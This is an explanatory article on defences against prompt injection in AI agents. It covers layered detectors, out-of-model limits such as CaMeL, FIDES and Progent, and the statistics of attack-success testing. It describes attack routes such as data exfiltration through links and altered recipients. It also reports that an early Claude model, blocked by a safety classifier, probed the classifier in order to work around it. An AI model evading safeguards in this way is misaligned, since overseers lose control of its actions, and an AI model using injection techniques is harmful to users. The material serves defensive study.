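Anthropic tested Opus 4.8, Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 together, so readers can compare their results on each surface. The Opus 4.6 figures, which VentureBeat took from that model's own system card, come from an earlier round of testing. The row for Fable 5.1, a September 2026 model, comes from a later one. Results for the same model can differ between rounds. Anthropic reports a rate of 0.54% for Opus 5 in the model's own system card, but 0.18% in the comparison with Fable 5.1. Those rates represent about 15 and 5 successful attacks in 2,800 attempts each, a difference as large as some of the gaps between models.

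In coding, probes stopped about 70% of the attacks that succeeded without them on Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. In computer use, they stopped only 28% for Opus 4.8 and 35% for Sonnet 5. They stopped about half for Opus 5, but that figure is based on 15 successful attacks without probes and 7 with them. When Anthropic turned off Opus 5's reasoning mode, probes made no measurable difference.

Cherny's claim was about auto mode in Claude Code, but the zero in the Opus 5 card comes from browser tests in Claude Cowork. In the card's coding tests, which used probes but no action classifier, attacks still succeeded in 4 of the 40 scenarios. Auto mode may well bring that number to zero, since its classifier would add another check, but Anthropic's coding tests didn't include it.

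OpenAI has published comparable information for the three versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks generated by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated red-teaming model, succeeded against Sol. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

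These figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's because the attacks and tasks were different. The choice of test can even reverse the ranking of one company's models. Luna was the most resistant of the three in OpenAI's indirect tests, but the easiest to hijack when Anthropic ran all three on the Gray Swan benchmark. Less public information is available about other developers' models. In a comparison of safety documents from mid-2026, VentureBeat found no injection results for Google's Gemini 3 models and listed only one public benchmark for Meta's Llama models.

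### Would the same attack get past both layers?

The benefit of a second detector depends on which attacks it misses. Suppose that testers collect 1,000 attacks that would hijack an unprotected agent. The probe misses 20% of them, or 200, and the action classifier misses 10%, or 100, when the testers try it separately. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on the overlap. The share that gets past both is

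P(both miss) = P(probe misses) × P(classifier misses, given that the probe missed).

If the two detectors fail independently, the classifier misses 10% of the 200 attacks that passed the probe, the same share as it misses of all attacks. It then lets through 20, and the combined rate is 2%. If the probe also misses all 100 attacks that the classifier misses, the combined rate is 10%, and the probe has added nothing. Between these cases, a classifier that missed 30% of the attacks that passed the probe would let through 60, for a combined rate of 6%. The rate could also be below 2% if the detectors tended to miss different attacks, and it would be zero if no attack got past both.

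Anthropic has good reason to expect little overlap between the attacks the probe misses and those the classifier misses. The probe examines text and the classifier examines actions, so wording that hides an injection from the probe won't by itself make a dangerous action look safe. But some attacks are difficult for both, including forged approvals and polite emails asking the agent to share a file with a new colleague. Such an email contains nothing that resembles a hostile command, and sharing a file is normal for an agent.

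Anthropic doesn't publish how often the classifier stops attacks that have already passed the probe, which is the figure needed to settle the matter. Its browser results give indirect evidence. If the probes missed 30% of the 1,150 successful attacks there, as they did for most models in coding, about 340 would have reached the classifier. Only 2 got past both layers, so the classifier would have missed fewer than 1 in 100 of the attacks that reached it. That would be an excellent result even if the layers aren't strictly independent.

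The coding results are less encouraging about whether the probes catch attacks that the model misses. About 36 attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 without probes, and about 33 succeeded with them. If the probes had worked as well for Mythos 5 as for the other models, about 11 would have succeeded. Most of the attacks that worked on this model apparently also escaped the probes, although with so few successes, one or two persistent attacks could account for much of the difference.

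Even if the layers are independent, 20 of the 1,000 invented attacks get through, and an attacker who finds one can keep using it. Anthropic says its attackers refine their attacks against the model, but doesn't say whether the browser red-teamers could also revise an attack after auto mode blocked it.

### Uneven progress

In Anthropic's results, newer and more capable models don't do better on every surface, which they should if training steadily made models more resistant. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 32 times as often as attacks on Sonnet 5, a less capable model. In computer use the order was reversed, and attacks succeeded 0.82% of the time against Mythos 5 and 2.25% against Sonnet 5. Resistance that a model learns on one surface evidently doesn't carry over fully to another.

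The reasoning mode had similarly mixed effects. Turning it on cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 in coding from 17.44% to 7.03%, but raised it in the browser from 17.8% to 31.5%. A developer who tested only coding might therefore turn reasoning on in a browser product, where it makes the agent easier to hijack.

Opus 4.8 also appears to have done worse in coding than Opus 4.6. None of 200 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6, while attacks on Opus 4.8 broke 23 of 40 scenarios with its reasoning mode on and 38 with it off. Some of this difference may reflect a stronger attacker rather than a weaker model. The attacker may also explain some of the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Gray Swan's coding attacker had trained on a set of earlier models, and if that set included Opus 4.8, the attacker had practised on that model but not on Opus 5.

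Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection evaluation in the system card. On the Gray Swan benchmark, an attacker's chance of success within 15 attempts fell to 1.0%. But Anthropic cautions that the new model is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances. Pasted text may be one of them, given the warning in the developer guide. A model can therefore improve on all the reported injection tests and still become more vulnerable in a situation they don't cover.

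Layered safeguards are partly a response to this unevenness. Anthropic can't be sure that each new model will be at least as resistant as the last, but auto mode protected Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 equally well in the browser test. Anthropic can also change the detectors without changing the model, as the comparison of old and new safeguards on the same four models showed. The case for layers is therefore stronger than the case for training alone, at least where the detectors work well. In the published computer use results, probes stopped a much smaller share of attacks, so protection depended more on the model's own resistance.

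### The price of caution

Because injections are rare, a detector's false alarms can easily outnumber its correct ones. Suppose agents read a million tool results and 100 of them contain injections. A probe that catches 90% of the injections and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless results would raise 90 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. If each alarm stopped the agent, users would lose about eleven harmless tasks for every attack prevented. If an alarm only made the agent more careful, users would lose fewer harmless tasks, but more attacks might succeed.

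The Opus 5 card gives no false-alarm rates for the probes or for auto mode, so readers can't work out how much of a problem false alarms are in Anthropic's products. The company does describe one false alarm from its internal use of an early version of Opus 5, when a classifier that checks proposed code changes blocked the model's work. The model then ran the classifier on parts of the input to find what had triggered the alarm, so that it could work around it. The case shows that an agent may try to get around a safeguard to finish a task, even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic found attempts to get around classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

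Some safeguards remove useful functions altogether. During the 2025 trial of its browser agent, Anthropic blocked access to several categories of high-risk websites, including financial services. Blocking a bank's website prevents the agent from making fraudulent transfers there, but also from helping the user pay a bill.

Auto mode was meant to reduce how often Claude Code interrupts users with routine requests for permission. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions have let the classifier decide by default. This saves users time, but they lose a chance to notice a suspicious action themselves. To judge whether the time saved is worth that loss, they would need to know how auto mode compares with a person who reviews each request, and how many legitimate actions it blocks. Anthropic's injection tests compare it only with an agent that has no added safeguards.

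## The case for limits enforced outside the model

Auto mode lets a classifier make decisions that users used to make, but a classifier is also a model, and attackers may learn to deceive it. Many security researchers would rather assume that someone will eventually deceive the model, and rely on ordinary software to limit the damage. One such out-of-model defence is a rule in a payment program that refuses to pay any account that isn't on the user's list. Injected text can't change the program's decision, however persuasive it is, because the program never reads it.

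*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of enforcing limits outside the model to the reference monitor, a concept from 1972. A reference monitor checks every access to a resource, resists tampering by attackers, and is small enough for people to verify. A language model is unsuitable for this job because nobody can verify how it will respond to every possible input.

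### Rules about what an agent may combine

The simplest limits restrict which abilities an agent has at the same time. Willison calls three of them the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content and have the agent send out the private data. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers share code. With the connector, an agent could read public bug reports, which anyone can write, read the user's private projects, and publish proposed code changes, where an attacker could collect the stolen data.

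It is hard to block every way an agent can send data out. An agent that can load an image from the web can put stolen text in the image's address, and it can do the same with a link it shows the user. Vendors have usually responded to reported attacks by closing the particular channel used. But users can now connect tools from several makers to one agent, and a tool that is harmless alone may add the ability an attack needs. Willison therefore advises users to avoid the combination altogether.

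The trifecta covers only data theft. In the Gray Swan competition, the spoofed marketing email made the agent hide a message about a deadline, and no data had to leave the mailbox. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) also covers attacks like this. Under the rule, an agent may have at most two of three properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the developer must find another reliable check.

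In Meta's example, an email assistant could comply by reading messages only from trusted senders or by working in a test environment without real data. It could also read everything but send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. An agent can also change its configuration during a session. It could browse the open web first and gain access to internal systems later, provided software has permanently cut off its outside communication.

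These rules don't depend on recognising malicious text, so attackers can't defeat them with better wording. But they also restrict useful agents. The assistant that most people want reads strangers' mail, knows its user's affairs and sends replies, so it has all three properties. Restricting it to trusted senders protects less than it seems to, because a friend may forward a stranger's message. Meta concedes that the rule is a poor fit for some of the most wanted uses, such as agents that work in the background, where asking for approval is disruptive or ineffective.

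### CaMeL: planning before reading

More elaborate designs let an agent keep all three properties but control how data moves between them. Many build on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposes dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's output by name, so it can have the software display "email summary 1" without seeing the summary.

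Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design. If the task requires Bob's email address, the quarantined model has to find it in text that an attacker may have altered. The attacker can supply a different address, and the agent will send the document there even though the privileged model has read nothing hostile. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), they proposed a system called CaMeL to address this. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison called it the first credible defence he had seen that didn't just add more AI.

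Suppose a user asks the agent to send the document Bob asked for to the address in his email. The privileged model works from this request alone and writes a program in a restricted form of the programming language Python. Simplified, it might look like this:

```
email = get_last_email(sender="Bob")
name = ask_quarantined_model("Which document does Bob want?", email)
address = ask_quarantined_model("Which address does Bob give?", email)
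document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email and passes it to the quarantined model, which returns a document name and an address. The interpreter stores each value with tags that record where it came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. The tags on the name and address show that they came from Bob's email. The document's tag might list the colleagues the user has shared it with.

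Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny". One policy might let the agent read mail at any time but send it only to recipients the user trusts. If the address is unknown, the interpreter can ask the user.

Now suppose an attacker has managed to get text into the email, perhaps through an older message that Bob quoted.

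| Aim of the planted text | Result |
|---|---|
| Forward the whole inbox to the attacker | The attack fails. The program has no step for forwarding the inbox, and the quarantined model can't call tools. |
| Replace Bob's address with the attacker's | The quarantined model may return the attacker's address. The policy stops the email unless the address counts as trusted or the user approves it. |
| Replace the document's name with that of a confidential file | The interpreter may fetch the wrong file. A policy that checks permitted readers stops the email if Bob may not see the file. If he may, he receives it. |

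*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between attacks that need an extra tool call and attacks that only change the arguments of a call the task already requires. CaMeL prevents the extra calls by design, because the privileged model writes the plan before either model reads the email. Its protection against changed arguments depends on the policy. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives altered recipients and file names as examples of what CaMeL can block, but CaMeL can block them only when the tags reveal a conflict. If Bob may read both files, the tags reveal no conflict when the wrong one is sent. An attacker who controls Bob's mailbox could therefore use his trusted address to obtain any file that Bob is allowed to see.

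### FIDES and Progent

CaMeL's privileged model has to plan the task in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system in which the model can plan one step at a time. FIDES labels every piece of data to show whether it is trusted and who may read it. Anything made from several pieces is untrusted if any piece is, and only people who may read all the pieces may read the result. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one report, and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

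Before each tool call, ordinary software applies rules based on these labels. If a call has serious consequences, the model must have chosen it without seeing untrusted data. If a call sends data out, every recipient must be a permitted reader.

On its own, the rule about untrusted data would stop most useful work as soon as the agent opened an email. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables and shows the planning model only their names. When the next step depends on what an email contains, the planning model can query a quarantined model and restrict the form of its output. For a request such as "if there is a meeting invitation, add it to my calendar", the output can be limited to yes or no. An attacker can make that output wrong but can't fit an instruction into it. The attacker can still invent a meeting, and FIDES will copy its details into the calendar.

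*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that developers can add to an existing agent without rebuilding it. The system sits between the agent and its tools and blocks any call that is not permitted by a policy, which lists the allowed calls and arguments. A model writes the initial policy from the user's request and may propose changes as the agent learns more.

Suppose the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first, the agent may only search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account. The agent now needs permission to read mail and post to Slack, so the model proposes a longer list of allowed calls. A solver, a program that checks logical conditions, determines whether the new list would permit any call that the old one didn't. If so, the change needs approval. If the change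 would only remove permissions, Progent applies it automatically.

One of the recent messages may then contain an injected instruction to forward the inbox. The instruction might lead the model to propose adding the email-sending tool to the list, but the solver would detect the new permission, and the change would again need approval.

### What the software guarantees

These guarantees apply to tool calls and don't rule out every successful injection. In CaMeL, untrusted text can't add a step to the plan or send a value where a policy forbids it. FIDES stops untrusted text from influencing the choice of consequential calls, except through restricted answers its rules allow, and stops data from flowing directly to people who aren't permitted to read it. In Progent, the set of permitted calls can't grow without approval. Clever wording can't change how the software applies these rules, but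 the guarantees hold only if the labels and policies are right and the software has no flaws.

Someone first has to decide which data to trust. Most of these systems treat whatever the user enters as trusted, including text pasted from a stranger's email. Narisetty and colleagues also warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if somebody forgets to label it.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with injected attacks. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, they counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its rules enforced. But they labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company can't do the same with its own data, because it doesn't know where future attackers will hide their instructions. The result therefore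 shows that the rules work when the labels are right, but not how often people would get the labels right.

Costa and colleagues' count also depends on what they considered a successful attack. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks on FIDES, but they excluded all three after checking the results by hand. They excluded cases where the software blocked the call, the rules permitted the action, or the attack changed only text.

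The enforcing software can have flaws too. When a program fails, CaMeL tries again. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that the new attempt starts with clean tags even though it depends on error messages from the previous round, which untrusted data can influence. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the use of Python, because some Python features make it hard to establish in advance how information will flow, and recommends a simpler language designed for security. Engineers can repair such flaws, and *The LLMbda Calculus* describes an alternative interpreter with a mathematical proof that it follows its specification.

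Badly written policies are harder to eliminate. If a policy lets an agent send money to anyone, the software will permit a transfer to a thief. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand. Models make mistakes too. On another benchmark, ASB, attacks succeeded 70.3% of the time without the defence and 3.9% of the time against Progent with policies written by a model. Most of the remaining failures involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones. Shi and colleagues could bring the rate to zero with hand-written rules, but a person had to know which tools to trust.

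An attacker can also do harm without breaking any rule. Progent doesn't protect against actions that the task permits, such as choosing the attacker's hotel from a list of suitable ones. Shi and colleagues excluded two attacks of this kind from their AgentDojo tests. They argue that a person couldn't detect such an attack either, since the attacker could change the hotel's description.

None of the three systems prevents a model from writing misleading text. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a malicious email causes the quarantined model to write an empty summary, which FIDES then sends to the intended person. If a false summary persuades the user to pay a fraudulent invoice, the attacker gets the money even though the agent made no forbidden calls.

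Finally, an agent can reveal information through what it does. If it emails a supplier only when the user's bank balance is above a certain amount, a supplier who receives the email learns something about the balance, even if the email doesn't mention it. FIDES doesn't prevent these indirect leaks, because doing so would rule out most calls with visible effects once the agent had read anything private. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system.

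### Users who approve everything

CaMeL and Progent can ask the user about actions or permissions that the rules don't settle. The answer can give the agent information it lacks, such as whether an address really belongs to Bob. But asking only helps if the user knows the answer and takes the time to think. Someone who asked the agent to use the address in Bob's email may not know the address by heart, and will expect to see an unfamiliar one.

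People who get frequent approval requests are less likely to answer them carefully. A person who sees 20 requests a day will see about 7,300 in a year. If one of them comes from an attack, thousands of harmless requests may have taught the person to click "yes" without reading. Willison quotes CaMeL's developers on this danger, which they call user fatigue, and points out that even experts have lapses. The security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email in 2025 when he was jet-lagged.

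Progent is designed to request user approval less often. In its AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates would have expanded the agent's permissions, and the software could apply the rest automatically. That is encouraging, but the figure doesn't show how many requests a user would face in a working day, because it is a share of updates, not a count.

Shi and colleagues also simulated a careless user, who accepted every proposed expansion. The attack success rate still fell from 39.9% without a defence to 1.0%. Progent's guarantee doesn't restrict permissions that the user approves, so much of this reduction must come from the model that wrote the policies, which apparently seldom proposed the permissions the attacker needed. An initial policy that never changed was almost as effective, with an attack success rate of 2.5%.

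When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, the rate fell to zero. But Shi and colleagues assumed that this reviewer would never allow unrestricted payments and would reject malicious recipients, so zero is what a vigilant user could achieve. The 1.0% rate is a better guide to what happens when nobody reviews the policy carefully, at least for these attacks.

### An attack designed for Progent

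Most published success rates for out-of-model defences come from static test sets. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues instead tested Progent with an attack designed to exploit the model that writes Progent's policies. The planted text described the harmful action as a harmless, necessary and already authorised step, to get the model to add it to the list of permitted calls.

The table shows average attack success rates from three runs on AgentDojo, with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the policy writer.

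| Tasks | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

On average, the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, which suggests it was weak. Narisetty and colleagues think the reassuring wording meant for the policy writer may have made the agent less likely to follow the instruction. A real attacker could use whichever attack worked better for each kind of task, which would raise the mean to 4.8%. The workspace tasks also lower every average, because the agent ignored the injections there even without a defence. For banking and Slack alone, using the better attack for each gives a mean of 7.3%, compared with 38.7% for the undefended agent.

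The test was also limited to one hand-written attack template, with no automated search for better wording, and to eight user tasks of each kind. The work hasn't been peer reviewed, and LaunchSafe, the company behind it, builds security tools based on this approach. Narisetty and colleagues say the result is consistent with out-of-model defences being harder to beat but doesn't establish it.

Shi and colleagues had already tried three adaptive attacks, one of them generated automatically, on agents running GPT-4o. Narisetty and colleagues report that success rates stayed between about 0.5% and 4.2%. Agreement between the two studies makes it less likely that Progent's low rates are specific to one model. An attack that uses only actions Progent already permits would be a more informative test, because Progent would not be expected to block it. Narisetty and colleagues plan to study this next.

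### The price in completed tasks

Defences outside the model block some legitimate work, and estimates of how much vary widely. The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents completed with and without each defence.

| Defence and source | Tasks | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, its developers | AgentDojo, with OpenAI's o3 | 84% | 77% |
| CaMeL, *The LLMbda Calculus* | Banking only | About 75%, with policy checks off | 37.5% |
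| FIDES, Costa and colleagues | Mean of four task groups, with GPT-4o | 84% | 50% |
| Progent, Narisetty and colleagues | Mean of three task groups, under attack, with Qwen2.5-7B | 45% | 27% |

The figures for CaMeL's own tests come from Narisetty and colleagues' survey of these systems. In a separate test of CaMeL by He and colleagues, no attacks succeeded, but the agent's usefulness dropped by about 20%. Shi and colleagues report that GPT-4o completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. The loss in the later test may be partly due to its much weaker model, which had to write the policies as well as do the work.

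With FIDES, the share of tasks completed fell from 98.8% to 52.5% in banking and from 93.3% to 47.6% in Slack. The losses came from tasks in which the agent had to decide what to do based on data it had just read, which made up more than 40% of each group. For example, a user might ask the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading it exposes the planning model to untrusted text, so FIDES blocks the payment requested in the file, as intended, even though the user wanted the bill paid.

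Other failures were ordinary mistakes, such as confusing the names of variables, and better models make fewer of them. FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks with the reasoning model o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. Both models date from 2024, so current ones would probably fail fewer tasks. But a better model still can't complete tasks that the rules forbid. For those, the developer has to relax a rule, find a trustworthy source for the instructions, or have the agent ask the user.

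Some developers deliberately accept a loss of capability. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere that recommends building agents for limited purposes, so that they can't carry out arbitrary tasks. A company that needs an agent to sort invoices may lose nothing this way, but a general assistant would lose much of what it is sold to do.

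AttriGuard, a defence by He and colleagues, makes the opposite trade. It keeps the agent useful but offers no guarantee of security. Before each tool call, it runs the agent again with the commands in the outside text weakened, and blocks the call if the agent no longer makes it. This reduced completed tasks by only about 3% and stopped every attack in a static test. But AttriGuard relies on how models behave, and attackers who adapted to it succeeded 6.6% of the time against an agent running Gemini 2.5.

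These defences also cost money, because developers usually pay for models by the token. CaMeL's developers report that it uses about 2.8 times as many input tokens as an undefended agent, and He and colleagues report about five times as many tokens in total. In Narisetty and colleagues' test, agents protected by Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

### Limits in shipped agents

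The external limits that ship with agents tend to be simpler than CaMeL or FIDES. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes several agents with sandboxes, which restrict the files and programs an agent can reach. The assistant OpenClaw can run its tools in containers, which are isolated environments on the same machine, but users have to turn this on. Its developers warn that the containers are "not a perfect security boundary". Another tool, nono, uses the operating system's core to block access to sensitive files and keeps passwords out of the agent's memory.

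Sandboxes help against attacks that try to take over a computer. They do much less for an agent that needs access to the user's mailbox, because the harmful action may be sending an ordinary email. Preventing that requires rules about recipients and data, which CaMeL, FIDES and Progent provide.

Developers have to rebuild their agent around CaMeL, but they can add Progent more easily. Shi and colleagues tested Progent with LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK, two popular toolkits for building agents, and with OpenHands, a finished coding agent. The attack success rate fell to around 1% in each case. Users can also run Progent as a separate program between an agent and its outside tools, without changing the agent, but then it can't check tools built into the agent itself. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adapts CaMeL to groups of agents and tests it with five models.

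Limits are harder to enforce on agents that operate a screen. Progent can check the recipient of an email because the recipient is a separate argument in the tool call. A mouse click contains only a position on the screen, and the same position may be a harmless link on one page and a payment button on the next. Shi and colleagues say Progent doesn't yet apply to such agents, and suggest restricting clicks to certain areas of the screen. That would keep an agent inside one application but wouldn't stop it from pressing the wrong button there.

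## What a test result of zero shows

Where ordinary software can't enforce limits, an agent depends on its model and detectors for protection. Only tests can show how well these work, and the best possible result is zero successful attacks. Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 with auto mode on, after professional red-teamers made ten attempts in each of 129 browser scenarios. How much this result proves depends on how many separate trials the test contained and which attacks the testers tried.

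### The highest rate that fits a zero

A clean result can be luck. Suppose a share p of all the scenarios that testers might have written would break, meaning that at least one of the ten attempts would succeed. The testers try n scenarios, and these are independent, so the result in one gives no information about the result in another. Each scenario holds with probability 1 − p, and the chance that all of them hold is

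(1 − p)^n.

If 1% of scenarios were breakable, a test of 129 would still come out clean 27% of the time. If 5% were breakable, it would come out clean about once in 750 tests. Zero is therefore weak evidence against a rate of 1% and strong evidence against a rate of 5%. Statisticians usually draw the line at the rate for which a clean result would have had a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

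If none of the attacks in a test of n scenarios succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate is close to 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 129 scenarios, the limit is 2.3%.

The 2.3% limit means that if more than 2.3% of scenarios were breakable, a test of this size would have found at least one of them more than 95% of the time. The true rate may be far below the limit, or exactly zero. The limit does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being under 2.3%, because that probability also depends on what people knew about the product before the test.

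| Independent trials, all without a success | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 28 | 10.1% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A developer who wants to claim a rate below 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 independent trials without a successful attack. If one attack succeeded, the developer would need about 47,000 trials. To reach 30,000, Anthropic would need more than 230 times as many browser scenarios as it has now. If each scenario took an engineer an hour to build and check, 30,000 would take about 15 years of full-time work.

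With auto mode on, attackers broke one of the 129 scenarios against the older Opus 4.8 and none against Opus 5. The same calculation gives an upper limit of 3.6% for Opus 4.8 and 2.3% for Opus 5, so the test can't show that auto mode protects the newer model any better.

### Why 1,290 attempts are not 1,290 trials

If all ten attempts fail in each of 129 scenarios, putting the 1,290 failures into the formula gives a limit of 0.23%, a tenth of the limit for 129 failures. This lower limit is justified only if all 1,290 attempts are independent, but the ten attempts in each scenario share a user request, a set of web pages and a harmful goal. If the agent resists the first nine because the goal is obviously suspicious, it will probably resist the tenth for the same reason.

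In Anthropic's tests without safeguards, attempts on the same scenario tended to succeed or fail together. With Opus 5's reasoning mode on, about 48 of 1,290 attempts succeeded. If every attempt had been independent and equally likely to succeed, those successes would have been spread over about 40 scenarios. They fell in only 11, where more than four attempts in ten succeeded on average. Under the same assumption, attackers would have succeeded at least once against Opus 4.8 in about 126 of 129 scenarios, but they did so in 81.

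With auto mode on, no attempts succeeded against Opus 5, so clustering can't be measured, but there is no reason to assume that it disappeared. The cautious choice is to count scenarios, which gives an upper limit of 2.3%. This limit also covers the attempt-level rate, which can't be higher than the scenario-level rate when every scenario gets the same number of attempts. An upper limit below 2.3% for single attempts requires an assumption about how successes cluster.

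Repeating the test on other models doesn't add new scenarios either. Auto mode's five clean results, with Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5, are good evidence that it works with different models, but all five come from the same 129 environments. If Anthropic left out a kind of web page that defeats auto mode, all five tests would have missed that weakness.

### Fifteen attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark

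Attackers outside a laboratory may also try more than once, and Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark measures how much repeated attempts help. The firm built it with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several model developers, as a successor to the public competition described earlier. Participants looked for attacks on leading models in 28 new scenarios covering coding, computer use and other tools. Each attack tried to make the model take a harmful action that the user couldn't undo.

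After removing duplicates, the benchmark's builders selected 1,130 attacks that worked well across several models, an average of about 40 per scenario. Testers can run these attacks against a new model and calculate the chance that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 or 15 attempts. If attempts were independent, the chance of success within 15 attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^15, where p is the success rate for one attempt. The table compares this prediction with the rates that Anthropic reports.

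| Model | Observed, 1 attempt | Predicted, 15 attempts | Observed, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |

Rounding makes the first row uncertain. Opus 5's published rate of 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, which gives a prediction between 2.2% and 3.7%, so the real gap between the predicted and observed rates may be tiny. Rounding hardly matters for Sol, whose observed rate is only about half the prediction.

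The most likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to break than others. If one scenario has a 6.2% chance of breaking per attempt and another never breaks, their average for one attempt is 3.1%, the same as Sol's. Over 15 attempts, the first breaks 62% of the time and the second never does, so the average is 31%, well below 37.6%.

Sol's results would fit a stronger version of this pattern. If attacks succeeded on 14.5% of attempts in 6 of the 28 scenarios and never succeeded in the other 22, the overall success rate would be 3.1% for one attempt and 19.4% for fifteen. Anthropic doesn't publish results for each scenario, so the real distribution may be less extreme. Similarity between attacks could also contribute. In the earlier competition, Dziemian and colleagues found 63 successful attacks that were nearly copies of one template, and a model that resists one copy will probably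 resist the next.

An observed rate below the prediction is therefore only partly good news. It means that repeated attempts help less than predicted against a scenario picked at random, but an attacker who learns which kinds of task are weak can concentrate on those. In the invented example, an attacker who tried only the six weak scenarios would succeed within 15 attempts about 90% of the time.

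Unequal vulnerability also makes comparisons between models depend on the number of attempts. Attackers were roughly fifteen times as likely to break Sol as Opus 5 with one attempt, but ten times as likely within 15 attempts. Neither ratio is more correct than the other, so a claim that one model is "ten times safer" should state the number of attempts.

The benchmark is also small for measuring the strongest models. An average of 2.0% over 28 scenarios could come from one scenario that breaks 56% of the time and 27 that never break. Mythos 5 scored 2.6%, and that difference of 0.6 percentage points could also come from one scenario. Even a perfect score on 28 independent scenarios would leave an upper limit of 10.1% on the share of similar scenarios that could break.

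### Weak points behind a low average

Anthropic's own coding test of Opus 5 made more attempts per scenario (200), so it shows more clearly how successes were spread across scenarios. Only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, about 27 scenarios would have had a success. Because the test had only 40 scenarios, the share that 200 attempts could break in a larger set of similar coding tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 48%.

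In computer use, the average rate of 0.54% doesn't match the rate in any of the 14 scenarios, because about 7.5% of attempts succeeded in one scenario and none succeeded in the others. A company whose agent does work like that in the weak scenario would face about 14 times the published risk. Companies can't tell whether this applies to them, because Anthropic publishes the number of broken scenarios but not which tasks they covered or how often each one broke.

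The scenarios in which every attack failed are not proven safe either. Even if 200 attempts at one scenario were independent, 200 failures would leave an upper limit of 1.5% on the attack success rate. These attempts all came from the same automated attacker, so they were probably less varied than 200 attempts by different people. The 6,000 failed attempts on Fernando Irarrázaval's email assistant came from many people, but they also amount to fewer than 6,000 independent trials, because they all targeted one assistant with one set of rules.

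### Attacks from outside the test

Every calculation so far assumes that future attacks and scenarios will resemble those in the test. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise for similar attacks and scenarios, but gives no information about different ones.

Claude Code's auto mode provided an example in August 2026. According to Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, an outside firm commissioned by Anthropic tested it on 72 scenarios, ten times each, and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. If each scenario counts as one trial, the upper confidence limit on that rate is 4.1%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a new attack on auto mode that succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample.

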